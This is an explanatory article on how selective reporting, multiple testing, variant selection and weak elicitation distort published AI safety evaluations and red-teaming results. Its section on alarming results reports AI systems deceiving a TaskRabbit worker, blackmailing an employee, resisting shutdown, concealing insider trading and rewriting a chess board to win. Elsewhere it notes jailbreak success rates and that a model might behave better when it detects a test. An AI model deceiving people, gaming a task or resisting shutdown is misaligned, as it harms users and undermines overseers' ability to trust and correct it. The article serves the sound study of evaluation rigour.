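# Selective reporting, optional stopping and multiple testing in published AI safety evaluations

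## What a passed safety evaluation is supposed to show

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system behaves harmfully, or has a dangerous capability, under stated conditions. The companies that build large AI models run these tests before they release a model, and publish results in a document called a system card. Some evaluations use a fixed list of requests that the model should refuse. Others use red teaming, in which people or programs search for inputs that make the system misbehave.

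A grader decides whether each output counts as a failure. The grader can be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a classifier trained to recognise harmful text, or a second language model working from written instructions. The usual summary number is the attack success rate, the share of attempts to elicit harmful output that the grader counts as successful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 of them used this rate. Testers originally wanted to learn which kinds of attack worked, but *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes how red teaming is increasingly used to produce numbers as well. The paper treats the attack success rate as an estimate of something nobody observes directly: the probability that an attack drawn from some defined population would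 succeed. A reader of a system card wants to know that probability.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has typical examples. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1 with 100 harmful requests for information and 100 "dual-use" ones, which have both legitimate and harmful applications. The attacker extracted useful information on two of the dual-use requests and none of the harmful ones. Another contractor, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get the model to produce working exploits for known software vulnerabilities. It found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that defeats the safeguards across many tasks. Anthropic also tested the model on plainly harmful requests in seven languages. The model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of them without a system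 prompt (a developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's words) and to 99.53% on claude.ai, where it had one.

Those last two figures differ because the test configuration changed. A configuration is one full set of test choices: prompts, system prompt, sampling settings, random seed, tools, grader, and the cutoff at which a score becomes a failure. The failure rates are 5.33% and 0.47%, an elevenfold difference for the same underlying model. Anthropic published both and added that it deliberately grades this test conservatively, so some responses that discouraged the harm still counted as failures.

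### When a pass is evidence

Gray Swan's score of zero is consistent with the claim that Fable 5.1 seldom gives useful help with harmful requests of that kind. It supports the claim only if the same attacker would probably have scored higher against a model that did give such help, because an attacker too weak to break any model would also have scored zero.

The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo bases her account of evidence on a severity requirement. In its weakest form, given in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), nobody has evidence for a claim if nothing has been done to rule out the ways it could be false. If a method was practically guaranteed to agree with the claim, the result is "bad evidence, no test". Her *Severe Testing* (2025) gives the fuller version, in which the claim must agree with the data and, with high probability, "would not have passed the test so well"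 had it been false. The severity of a safety evaluation is then the probability that it would have found a flaw if there were one. Many Bayesian statisticians deny that such probabilities should count once the data are in, but the requirement is a natural way to say what people want from a safety test.

A tester can measure severity to some extent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends a positive control, in which the tester runs the same attack procedure on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability and records how often this elicits the capability. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but that almost none publish the rate.

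Severity also depends on what the tester did with the results. Mayo uses the term "biasing selection effect" for selecting or generating data or hypotheses, or specifying a test criterion, in a way that violates the severity requirement, seriously alters it, or makes it impossible to assess. Even if a developer ran only one test and reported it faithfully, readers who have no way of knowing that cannot work out how severe the test was. They cannot distinguish its pass from one picked from twenty tests.

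Mayo's book describes a real case of the more blatant sort. Between 2007 and 2010 Duke University ran clinical trials in which a statistical model matched cancer patients to chemotherapies. A student later revealed that the model's developers had checked its predictions against held-out samples but kept only the samples that fitted best, removing over half. When researchers at another cancer centre repeated the exercise with the training and test data properly separated, the model predicted no better than chance.

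### Why selection works in reverse

The more familiar worry about selection in science is that it produces evidence for effects that do not exist. *Tour III Auditing*, a chapter of the same book, describes a fictional drug company whose product fails on all ten outcomes named in advance. The chief executive has the data split into subgroups until one shows a benefit, and announces that. If a drug does nothing, and a researcher makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one "significant" benefit is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

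A company releasing an AI model usually hopes to find no effect, meaning that the attacks fail, the harmful capability does not appear, or the two models do not differ. Selecting among such results usually hides a real flaw rather than inventing an effect, as the missing samples at Duke hid the model's errors. Remedies from ordinary science therefore do not carry over automatically. The standard remedy for the drug company's trick is to demand stronger evidence from each of the 20 comparisons before anyone announces an effect. If "effect" means "the model misbehaves", the same rule makes it easier for the model to pass, because declaring a failure takes stronger evidence.

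One exception is jailbreak research. A researcher who publishes a new jailbreak benefits from a high attack success rate, so selective reporting exaggerates that rate in the usual way. It is therefore worth asking whether the publisher of any result would have preferred a higher or lower number.

The relevant error for a reported pass is a false pass. The false-pass probability is the chance that an unsafe system would produce the favourable result that was reported. To define it, evaluators must first decide what counts as "unsafe", for instance a failure rate of 1% or more. The probability applies to the result *as reported*, so it includes the effect of any selection made before reporting. If the favourable result is that no flaw was found, severity is one minus the false-pass probability.

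### The baseline without selection

Take the cleanest case. A system fails on a share p of attempts. A tester decides in advance to make n attempts, makes them independently of one another in one fixed configuration, and reports all of them. Each attempt comes out clean with probability 1 − p, so all n come out clean with probability

(1 − p)^n.

With p = 1% and n = 300, this probability is 0.99^300, or 0.049. A system that fails once in a hundred attempts would pass all 300 about one time in twenty. Kaur calls this the false-certification probability and tabulates it for a range of test sizes. The 520 attempts in the second column match the size of AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100.

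| True failure rate | 250 attempts | 520 attempts | 2,100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

A test of a few hundred prompts is thus likely to catch a system that fails once in a hundred attempts but very unlikely to catch one that fails once in ten thousand. Smaller tests can miss even the higher failure rates of some current models. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that one attempt breaks the safeguards against chemical-weapons requests at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent at those rates, a test of 50 attempts would find no failures in Neon about one time in twenty and none in Astra about half the time.

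The same formula, run backwards, turns a clean result into an upper bound. Ask which failure rate would have made n clean attempts only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Any failure rate above 3/n would have produced at least one failure with a probability above 95%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication, provided that n exceeds 30. Their article credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?" The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the resulting test sizes: 29 trials without a failure to bound the rate below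 10%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%, or about ten times as many trials for each tenfold reduction in the bound.

Gray Swan's result of zero out of 100 is therefore consistent with any failure rate up to about 3%. The attacker succeeded twice on the dual-use requests, so the rule of three does not apply there, but the corresponding exact calculation gives an upper bound of about 6%.

Those bounds hold only if the 100 requests are independent trials, and often it is less clear how many independent trials were run. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the reply to the last, has run one trial. Starting again from scratch with a different operator would add a second. Applying the rule to Trajectory Labs' 6,500 requests to get an upper bound of 0.05% would therefore be a mistake. Fixed lists of prompts have a milder version of this problem, because their writers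 tend to produce many variants of the same few ideas. If a list of 520 prompts consists of families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between responses within a family, a standard correction makes it equivalent to roughly 150 independent prompts. The bound then rises from under 0.6% to about 2%.

A 95% bound is also not a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a Bayesian treatment of events that have not yet happened, warns that using the upper bound to be on the safe side can lead to errors in later predictions or decisions. It proposes incorporating whatever else is known about the rate.

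### Three claims that a test might support

People draw three different conclusions from safety tests. The most modest is that a failure exists, meaning that the system can be made to produce a particular output. One reproducible example establishes this, even if a team tried 10,000 prompts and published the only one that worked, so selective reporting does little damage here. But the claim depends on how the output is graded. Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks of Fable 5.1. On review, Anthropic concluded that one involved finding and patching a vulnerability, which its policy permits, and that the other ten consisted of separate requests that the policy also allows. In four of those ten sessions the testers did end up with a working exploit, with the help of a second, weaker model, and someone with a stricter definition of failure could count those four.

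A long search for failures doesn't measure how often a system fails. If a team tries 10,000 prompts and one causes a failure, it can't conclude that the system fails 0.01% of the time, because the prompts weren't sampled from a defined population and the team was probably changing them as it learned. The prompt that caused the failure may also do so every time an attacker uses it.

To claim that a system's failure rate is below some threshold, a tester needs a defined population of attempts, a count of all of them, and a fixed grader. Whether a failure can occur is a separate question from how often it occurs, and a result that proves a flaw exists can also be evidence for a lower failure rate. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a system fails on 1% or 0.5% of prompts, and finds exactly one failure in 520 prompts. At a 1% rate, the tester should have expected about five failures. A single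 failure is about seven times as probable at 0.5% as at 1%, so the result favours the lower rate even though it proves the flaw exists.

The largest claim is that the system is safe, which no number of test attempts can establish alone. A bound on the failure rate covers attempts like those in the test, and Kaur shows that without some assumption linking the test to actual use, it places no limit on failures in use. Kaur compared AdvBench and a second benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. (The queries came from ordinary traffic; there is no large public collection of real attacks.) Even a failure rate below 0.1% allows nearly ten thousand failures over ten million requests, and whether that is tolerable depends on what the failures are. Anthropic made a more careful claim about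 Fable 5.1, writing that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" and that it did not expect its safeguards to be perfectly robust. How much weight that claim deserves depends on how good the search for jailbreaks was.

The arithmetic above assumed that the tester had no choices left to make once results started to arrive. Real testers have at least three. They choose which results to report. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for the model GPT-6.1 Terra, has headings for a dozen or so evaluations, but readers can't tell from a list of published tests how many others went unpublished. Testers also choose the configuration, which can change a failure rate elevenfold, according to Anthropic's figures. And they choose when to stop, whether after 74 hours, after a fixed number of attempts, or once the numbers look good enough. Each choice can raise the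 false-pass probability above (1 − p)^n without changing the published result.

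## Running many evaluations and reporting some of them

Suppose that a system gives harmful help on 1% of requests, a rate its developer would call unsafe. The developer has ten suites of 160 prompts and counts a suite as passed if none of its prompts gets a harmful answer. The system passes any one suite with probability 0.99^160, or about 0.2, so on average it will pass two of the ten. If the developer publishes only those two suites, readers see 320 prompts with no failures. The rule of three would then put the failure rate below 0.94%, which is less than the true rate. All ten suites together would have shown about 16 harmful answers in 1,600 attempts.

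Trying many tests, variants or configurations changes error rates, a problem statisticians call multiplicity. How the rates change, and whether researchers need to correct for this, depends on the rule they use to draw a conclusion from the set of results.

### Any pass or every pass

Write b for the false-pass probability on one test, here 0.2. An unsafe system fails one test with probability 1 − b and fails all of k independent tests with probability (1 − b)^k. The chance that it passes at least one is therefore

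1 − (1 − b)^k.

With b = 0.2 and k = 10, the chance of at least one pass is 0.89, so a developer who is free to cite any pass will usually have one. The chance of at least three passes is 0.32, and the chance of passing all ten is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million.

Real tests are seldom independent. Suppose that one time in ten, something hides the flaw from all ten suites, such as a grader that cannot recognise this type of harm or a model that behaves better when it detects a test. The rest of the time, the system passes each suite independently with probability 1/9, so b is still 0.2 overall. The table compares this case with the two extremes.

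| Relation between the ten tests | At least one pass | At least three passes | All ten passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.0000001 |
| Shared cause hides the flaw one time in ten | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Results always agree | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Correlation between evaluations makes a lucky pass somewhat less likely, but it weakens the evidence from a full set of passes far more. If the evaluations share one blind spot, the chance that an unsafe system passes all of them rises from one in ten million to one in ten. Ten suites built by the same team and scored by the same grader may provide little more evidence than one.

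A developer might instead release a system only if it passes every test on a fixed list, and report every test. The tests usually cover different hazards, such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and a system is unsafe if it is unsafe on any of them. If a system is unsafe on cyberattacks, it can pass the whole list only by passing the cyberattack test, which happens with probability at most b. Tests for other hazards can only give it more chances to fail. The false-pass probability is therefore at most b, however many tests are on the list and however they correlate.

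Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. The hypothesis that the system is unsafe is a union (unsafe on the first hazard, or the second, and so on), and the developer rejects it only when every separate test rejects its own part. The developer therefore does not need to correct for the number of tests. But the rule gives no protection beyond b, and if the cyberattack test is weak, 49 excellent tests of other hazards will not make up for it.

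Drug regulators face the same choice between rules. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) assumes a 2.5% chance that a useless drug appears beneficial on one outcome. If success on any outcome is enough, the chance of a false success rises to about 5% with two independent outcomes, 7% with three and 22% with ten. It rises less if the outcomes are correlated. Some drugs must instead succeed on every one of several "co-primary" outcomes, a requirement that an earlier FDA draft lists among the cases where the error rate is not inflated.

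A developer who wants to be able to cite any pass can make each test stricter. The simplest method is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error probability by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false pass across ten suites to 5%, each suite can have a false-pass probability of at most 0.5%. Ruling out a 1% failure rate then takes 528 prompts per suite with no failures, compared with 299 if only one suite is run.

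Some claims, such as "at least eight of ten safeguards work", fall between the two rules. *Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis* (2021) covers claims of this form. One method, an extension of Bonferroni's, tests whether at least u of n safeguards work by multiplying the u-th smallest of the n p-values by n − u + 1. Each p-value is the probability of a result at least as favourable as the one observed if that safeguard did not work. The multiplier is n for "at least one", which gives the ordinary Bonferroni correction, and 1 for "all n", which gives the intersection-union result.

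Readers often cannot tell which rule a developer followed. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, Lawrence Chan, who works on model evaluations, gives an example from capability testing. OpenAI's 2024 post announcing GPT-4o covered six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3, and a different subset from the one in OpenAI's own GPT-4 post. Chan wondered whether GPT-4o had done worse than Claude 3 on the missing four, but readers could not tell from the post.

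### False alarms, and what it costs to prevent them

Running more tests also makes a safe system more likely to fail at least one. If a safe system takes 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm is 0.64, the same as for the drug company's subgroups. A developer who strictly followed the all-pass rule would therefore hold back a safe system nearly two times in three.

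The Bonferroni correction can also deal with this. It lowers the false alarm rate for each of the 20 tests to 5%/20, or 0.25%. The chance of at least one false alarm is no more than the sum of the separate chances, so it is at most 5% even if the tests are correlated.

Lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.25% makes a test more likely to miss a real flaw. Suppose that a flaw shifts the expected result by 2.5 standard errors. At a 5% rate, a result must be 1.64 standard errors above the safe level to set off the alarm, and the test detects this flaw with probability 0.80. At 0.25%, the threshold rises to 2.81 standard errors and the probability of detection falls to 0.38. The false-pass probability therefore rises from 0.20 to 0.62. Restoring the original probability of detection at the stricter rate would take a little over twice as many attempts per test.

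Chan describes a case in which this may have mattered. OpenAI tested whether access to GPT-4 helped people plan a biological attack, and split the task into five parts: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Students with access did better on three of the five parts, and experts with access did better on all five. OpenAI corrected for five separate tests and reported no statistically significant effect. According to Chan, adding the five parts together gives a significant effect for the experts. Choosing the total after seeing the results for each part is also a form of selection, but there was a good reason to prefer the total from the start, because an attacker has to complete all five steps. OpenAI could have avoided this problem by naming the total as the primary outcome in advance.

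A developer can often do better than Bonferroni by keeping the 5% alarm rate and repeating any test that sounds an alarm once, on fresh prompts. A safe system sets off the same alarm twice with probability 0.25%, the same as the Bonferroni rate for each test. The flaw in the example sets it off twice with probability of about 0.65, compared with 0.38 under Bonferroni. A safe system needs one repeat on average across the 20 tests. The repeat gives an unsafe system a second chance to pass, so b still rises from 0.20 to about 0.35. The developer should set the number of repeats beforehand and publish both results.

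Other corrections are less severe than Bonferroni's. Suppose five tests yield the p-values in the table below. A p-value is now the probability that a safe system would produce a result at least as bad as the one observed.

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.01 |
| 0.012 | 0.0100 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| 0.021 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 | 0.03 |
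| 0.045 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 | 0.04 |
| 0.300 | 0.0100 | 0.0500 | 0.05 |

Without correction, four of these results are significant at the 0.05 level. A Bonferroni correction leaves one, and Holm's procedure leaves two. Holm's procedure compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. It gives the same guarantee against false positives as Bonferroni and never finds fewer significant results, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni here except that it is simpler.

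The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among all the alarms raised. It finds the largest p-value that is within its limit and raises an alarm for that test and every test with a smaller p-value, which makes three here. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some forms of positive correlation. The procedure suits a developer who screens hundreds of behaviours and has staff to investigate the alarms, because missing a flaw may do far more harm than following a few false leads.

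Researchers have long disagreed about whether to correct for multiple comparisons at all. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman made the best-known case against routine correction in a 1990 article called "No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons". Corrections guard against the possibility that chance explains every association in the data. Rothman saw no reason for scientists to start from that possibility, since they study nature on the assumption that it has regularities to find. He also argued that correcting to avoid false leads makes researchers miss true ones.

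The psychologist Mark Rubin makes the argument more exact in *When to adjust alpha during multiple testing* (2021), which separates claims that need at least one significant result, claims that need all the results to be significant, and claims about each hypothesis individually. Rubin argues that only the first kind needs a correction. For example, a researcher may ask whether men drink more than women, whether the young drink more than the old, and whether the English drink more than Italians. Unless the researcher wants to claim that at least one of these is true, Rubin sees no need to worry about "erroneous answers to questions that they are not asking". *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) adds that several individual claims need no correction even when they come from the same study and the same data.

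The regulator replies that a drug company's questions are not really separate if it can win approval, or a line on the label, with whichever answer comes out well. The FDA therefore wants to control the chance of any false favourable conclusion among the primary and secondary outcomes. Another reply is that most alarms can be false even if each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, as Rubin would want. Suppose a team runs 100 tests. Five have a real flaw to find, and each of these detects it with probability 0.80. The other 95 have nothing to find. The team can expect four true alarms and nearly five false ones, so a reader who hears only about the alarms will be misled by more than half of them.

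Both replies depend on someone picking results from a larger set. Rubin's position is hard to fault for safety evaluations when a developer reports every test. A worrying result on cyberattacks is no less worrying because the developer also tested for chemical weapons, and readers who want to make a claim about all the tests together can correct for multiple testing themselves. They can't do this if the developer reports only some tests, because they don't know how many the developer ran.

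### The best of several variants

Developers usually train several versions of a model before choosing one to release. If they choose the version with the best test score and then publish that same score, it will tend to be better than the model's true performance. Each score depends partly on chance, and the version with the best score was probably luckier than most.

The effect can be large in a safety test of ordinary size. If ten versions all fail on 2% of prompts and each is tested on its own 300 prompts, they will average six failures each, but the best of the ten will average only 2.6. A developer who reported only the best result would publish a failure rate of about 0.9%, less than half the true rate, even though the prompts and grading were sound. If that version were tested again on 300 new prompts, it would average six failures like the rest.

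The best-documented example comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its organisers turn the votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied about two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers, mostly between January 2024 and April 2025. Public data left out unreleased models, so to find them the researchers collected 5,864 contests from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them.

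Arena let providers test model variants in private and publish only the one they released. *The Leaderboard Illusion* traced 27 private variants to Meta in the run-up to its release of Llama 4, or 43 counting a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. It traced ten to Google and seven to Amazon. These counts are approximate because models do not always identify themselves correctly. The conference version of the paper reports that Meta then made one model public, which ranked second on the leaderboard. That entry was misleading for another reason. In April, Willison (2025) recorded that Arena's organisers said the ranked Llama 4 model was a customised version tuned to human preferences, and that Meta should have made this clearer.

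Singh and colleagues estimated the benefit of private testing by simulating a family of variants with an average score of 1200 and taking the highest measured score from each batch. A summary in the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants. The main text and an appendix report about 50 points from 20 variants, apparently because the researchers revised the simulation in response to criticism.

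In a live experiment, the researchers also entered two identical copies of a model, Aya-Vision-8B, under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard.

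LMArena's organisers disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They pointed out that the intervals around the two identical models' scores overlapped, so the gap was noise. They called the variance in the original simulation arbitrary and estimated the true gain from testing 50 variants, with 3,000 votes each, at about 11 points. They argued that even this gain would fade as new votes arrived after a model's release. They also said that any provider could test private variants, and that they had helped Cohere test nine that year.

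Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a gain. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the organisers' technical note, separates luck in the measurement from real differences between variants, and argues that helping a provider find its best variant is part of a benchmark's job. The numbers in the paper's own appendix allow an estimate of how much each contributes. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of 6.3 points. The best of 50 independent measurements lies on average 2.25 standard errors above the mean, so the best of 50 identical variants would lead by about 14 points through luck alone. (An approximation in the appendix gives 18.) If the variants' true scores also vary, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the winner's measured lead over the average variant grows to about 47 points, of which about 43 reflect a real difference and would remain on a retest.

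The organisers are therefore right that most of a large gain would reflect a better model, at least by the standards of Arena's voters. But a provider that enters one variant is still at a disadvantage against one that enters 27. The number of variants each provider had tested also remained hidden. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) complained that the organisers' first reply had skipped this point, and asked for a footnote giving that number and the variants' scores. Under its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena still lets providers test several variants privately and sends them the results privately. It marks such a model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release.

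Chatbot Arena ranks models by how much people like their answers, so the episode shows how selecting among variants inflates a score, but not how often developers do the same with safety tests. Developers should choose the safest variant, and only the luck in its score is misleading. On a leaderboard, new votes can correct for that luck over time. A safety test before release often happens only once, so the luck stays in the published figure unless the developer tests the chosen variant again on fresh prompts.

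Outsiders can still ask how many hidden variants it would take to explain a result away. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate this for a model's lead over a rival on a leaderboard. The number depends on how correlated the hidden variants' scores are, because near-copies give a developer few extra chances at a high score. Across the correlations they considered, 27 related variants needed the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

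That correlation is easy to overestimate. In one family of related models, Yang and Chen found a correlation of 0.90 across all test questions but only 0.46 in the score used for the ranking. The score gave equal weight to two benchmarks, and the smaller one, with 1,319 questions, accounted for 91% of the random variation. Even if no variants were hidden, only three of 394 claims that one model beat the next on a public leaderboard had statistical support.

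A developer who runs a safety test several times and reports only the best result may get a clean result, with no failures, by luck. For a system that fails on 1% of prompts, the chance of at least one clean result in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − b)^k, where b is the chance of a clean result in one attempt. With 299 prompts, this chance stays below 5% only if there was a single attempt. With 520 prompts it stays below 5% for up to nine attempts, and with 1,000 prompts for nearly 1,200. A clean result on a large test is therefore very hard to get by luck alone, though a developer could still get one with a lenient grader or easy prompts.

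The top score in a ranking tends to overstate how good the model is, even when every result is reported. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *SOTA or Luck?* by repeatedly resampling a benchmark's tasks and re-ranking the models. Across 14 benchmarks, they estimated that luck had inflated the top score by between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the leaders' score of 79.2% was about 0.9 points too high, slightly more than the median record-setting improvement there in 2025 (0.8 points). Similarly, a model chosen for having the lowest attack success rate in a table will probably do somewhat worse in use.

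### Selecting alarming results

Researchers who study deception in AI systems, like those who publish jailbreaks, gain from finding bad behaviour. A demonstration that an AI system deceives its users or resists shutdown attracts more attention than a long series of uneventful transcripts.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, examines research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that a system's developers did not intend. It compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Enthusiasts collected such moments without counting how many other combinations Washoe had produced, or asking how often a fitting one would turn up by chance. The field collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every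 exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and discovered that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs.

Summerfield and colleagues' main example from AI is a story in OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, in which the model hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA and pretended to be blind. They point out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and had done the browsing because the model could not. OpenAI did not publish the prompts or the transcript, so outsiders cannot tell how much else the researcher contributed. Summerfield and colleagues found similar problems in experiments built around fictional scenarios. In one, a model blackmailed an employee after the experimenters had closed off other ways of reaching its goal.

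The paper also calls for control conditions. Several studies give a model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a task no matter what and to allow itself to be shut down, and report how often it resists the shutdown. The paper suggests testing the same conflict with a harmless subject, such as which of two desserts to recommend. If the model is just as inconsistent about desserts, the original result may reflect confusion about instructions more than a drive to survive.

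Some researchers state the limits of such demonstrations when they publish them. The team that showed a model trading on inside information and hiding it from its manager wrote that it was working from a single example. It called the result an "existence proof" and drew no conclusion about how likely the behaviour was in practice. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, described a note on whether a model could recognise tests as work in progress. It warned that the analysis was less rigorous than in its papers, but considered the results timely enough to share with other evaluators and decision-makers. Summerfield and colleagues accept that early release can be useful and praise the caveats, but they object that later writers cite the findings without those caveats.

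The existence-proof defence is sound for the claim that a system can produce a given output, but weaker for claims about what the output means. Suppose that one transcript in 10,000 reads like deliberate deception by accident. A search of 20,000 transcripts then has a 0.86 probability of finding at least one, by the same formula that gives the chance of an unsafe system passing by luck. To rule out accident, the researcher has to rerun the scenario and count how often the output recurs.

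Summerfield and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a striking example also report how often the behaviour occurred and under what circumstances. These counts can strengthen an alarming claim or weaken it. In a study where models played chess against a strong program, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which the critics agreed was fairly described as "often". The rate for DeepSeek's R1 was 8%. The study's definition of a hack also included moves that were only unexpected, so a bad move could have counted as cheating.

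## Choosing prompts, seeds, graders and settings

The chess researchers had to decide what counts as a hack, which is one of many choices within a single evaluation. A tester who makes these choices after seeing some results can change the reported rate substantially, even if they report every test.

The table lists the choices in roughly the order testers make them, and how each can make a system look safer than it is. In a refusal test, testers send harmful requests and check whether the model declines, so weak attacks make the model look safe. A dangerous-capability test measures whether the model can do something harmful, such as exploit a software vulnerability. A low score is reassuring here, so anything that makes the model perform badly also makes it look safe. Testers call the effort to get the model's best performance "elicitation".

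| Choice | What flatters a refusal test | What flatters a dangerous-capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt set and wording | Blunt requests in familiar wording | Confusing or incomplete instructions |
| System prompt | Safety instructions that some users won't have | No guidance on how to approach the task |
| Tools and effort | Weak attacks | Missing tools, little elicitation |
| Temperature and seed | Temperature zero, or a lucky seed | Untuned settings, or an unlucky seed |
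| Attempts per prompt | One | One |
| Grader | Overlooks harmful answers | Rejects correct answers in an unexpected format |
| Cutoff | Counts only the most harmful answers | Counts only complete solutions |
| Exclusions | Drops harmful answers that were hard to grade | Drops successful runs as invalid |

A researcher promoting a new jailbreak has the opposite incentives to those in the middle column.

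### Prompts and system prompts

Testers often use only part of a published prompt set. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, found that some evaluations used as few as 40 prompts and that many papers explained the selection poorly or not at all. Readers of such papers can't tell whether the researchers dropped prompts because of the results.

Some prompts don't test safety. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier jailbreak study. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts about political activities. A model that answers such prompts gets a high attack success rate even if its answers are harmless.

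The wording of requests also affects the measured failure rate. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, put 370 harmful requests to five models in five forms: the original English, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. No form was the most dangerous for every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful answers to 14.9% of requests in the original English and 6.5% in the mixed-language form, so a tester could more than halve the reported failure rate by choosing the wording.

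Different wordings also drew harmful answers on different requests. Depending on the model, between 5% and 13% of the requests tested got a safe answer in the original wording but a harmful one in at least one other form. Three of the four alternative forms used the same Chinese translation software, so a more varied set might have exposed more failures. Some tests are less sensitive to wording. *ManagerBench* (2025), a benchmark in which models must weigh operational goals against harm, reports that paraphrasing the goals changed one model's score by 5 points and three others' by less than 0.2.

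The effect of a system prompt is hard to predict. Anthropic's model failed less often with one than without, but Beyer and colleagues found the reverse for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They attacked it with GCG, a program that searches for a string of characters to add to a request so that the model complies. GCG succeeded on 77% of requests with Meta's recommended system message and 47% without it. Among the setups that kept a system message, the rate ranged from 71% to 85% depending on the chat template, the numerical precision and the filter on permitted characters. The researchers considered all of these setups reasonable attempts at the same test.

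### Weak elicitation

Suppose a model can solve half the tasks in a dangerous-capability test, but it refuses a third of the tasks and gives up early or misformats its answer on a fifth of the rest. If these problems are unrelated to difficulty, it will score 0.5 × 2/3 × 4/5, or 27%. A developer whose threshold for concern is 40% would report that the model scored well below that threshold.

AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* says that companies sometimes withhold crucial tools from the model, or let it fail by giving up or formatting answers incorrectly. It also notes that Anthropic called its scores on some tasks "not directly comparable" to those of METR, an independent evaluator. The post's author assumed that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, possibly for a good reason, and asked the company to explain. Testers may get low scores from weak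 elicitation without intending to, because good elicitation takes considerable resources and a tester who already has a reassuring score has little incentive to spend them.

Elicitation is meant to put an upper bound on what a model might do in use. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives two reasons why a test could set that bound too low. A human adversary might modify the model or build better tools around it, or ordinary use might bring out a dangerous behaviour that the test inputs did not. Testers use similar techniques to address both, including fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples).

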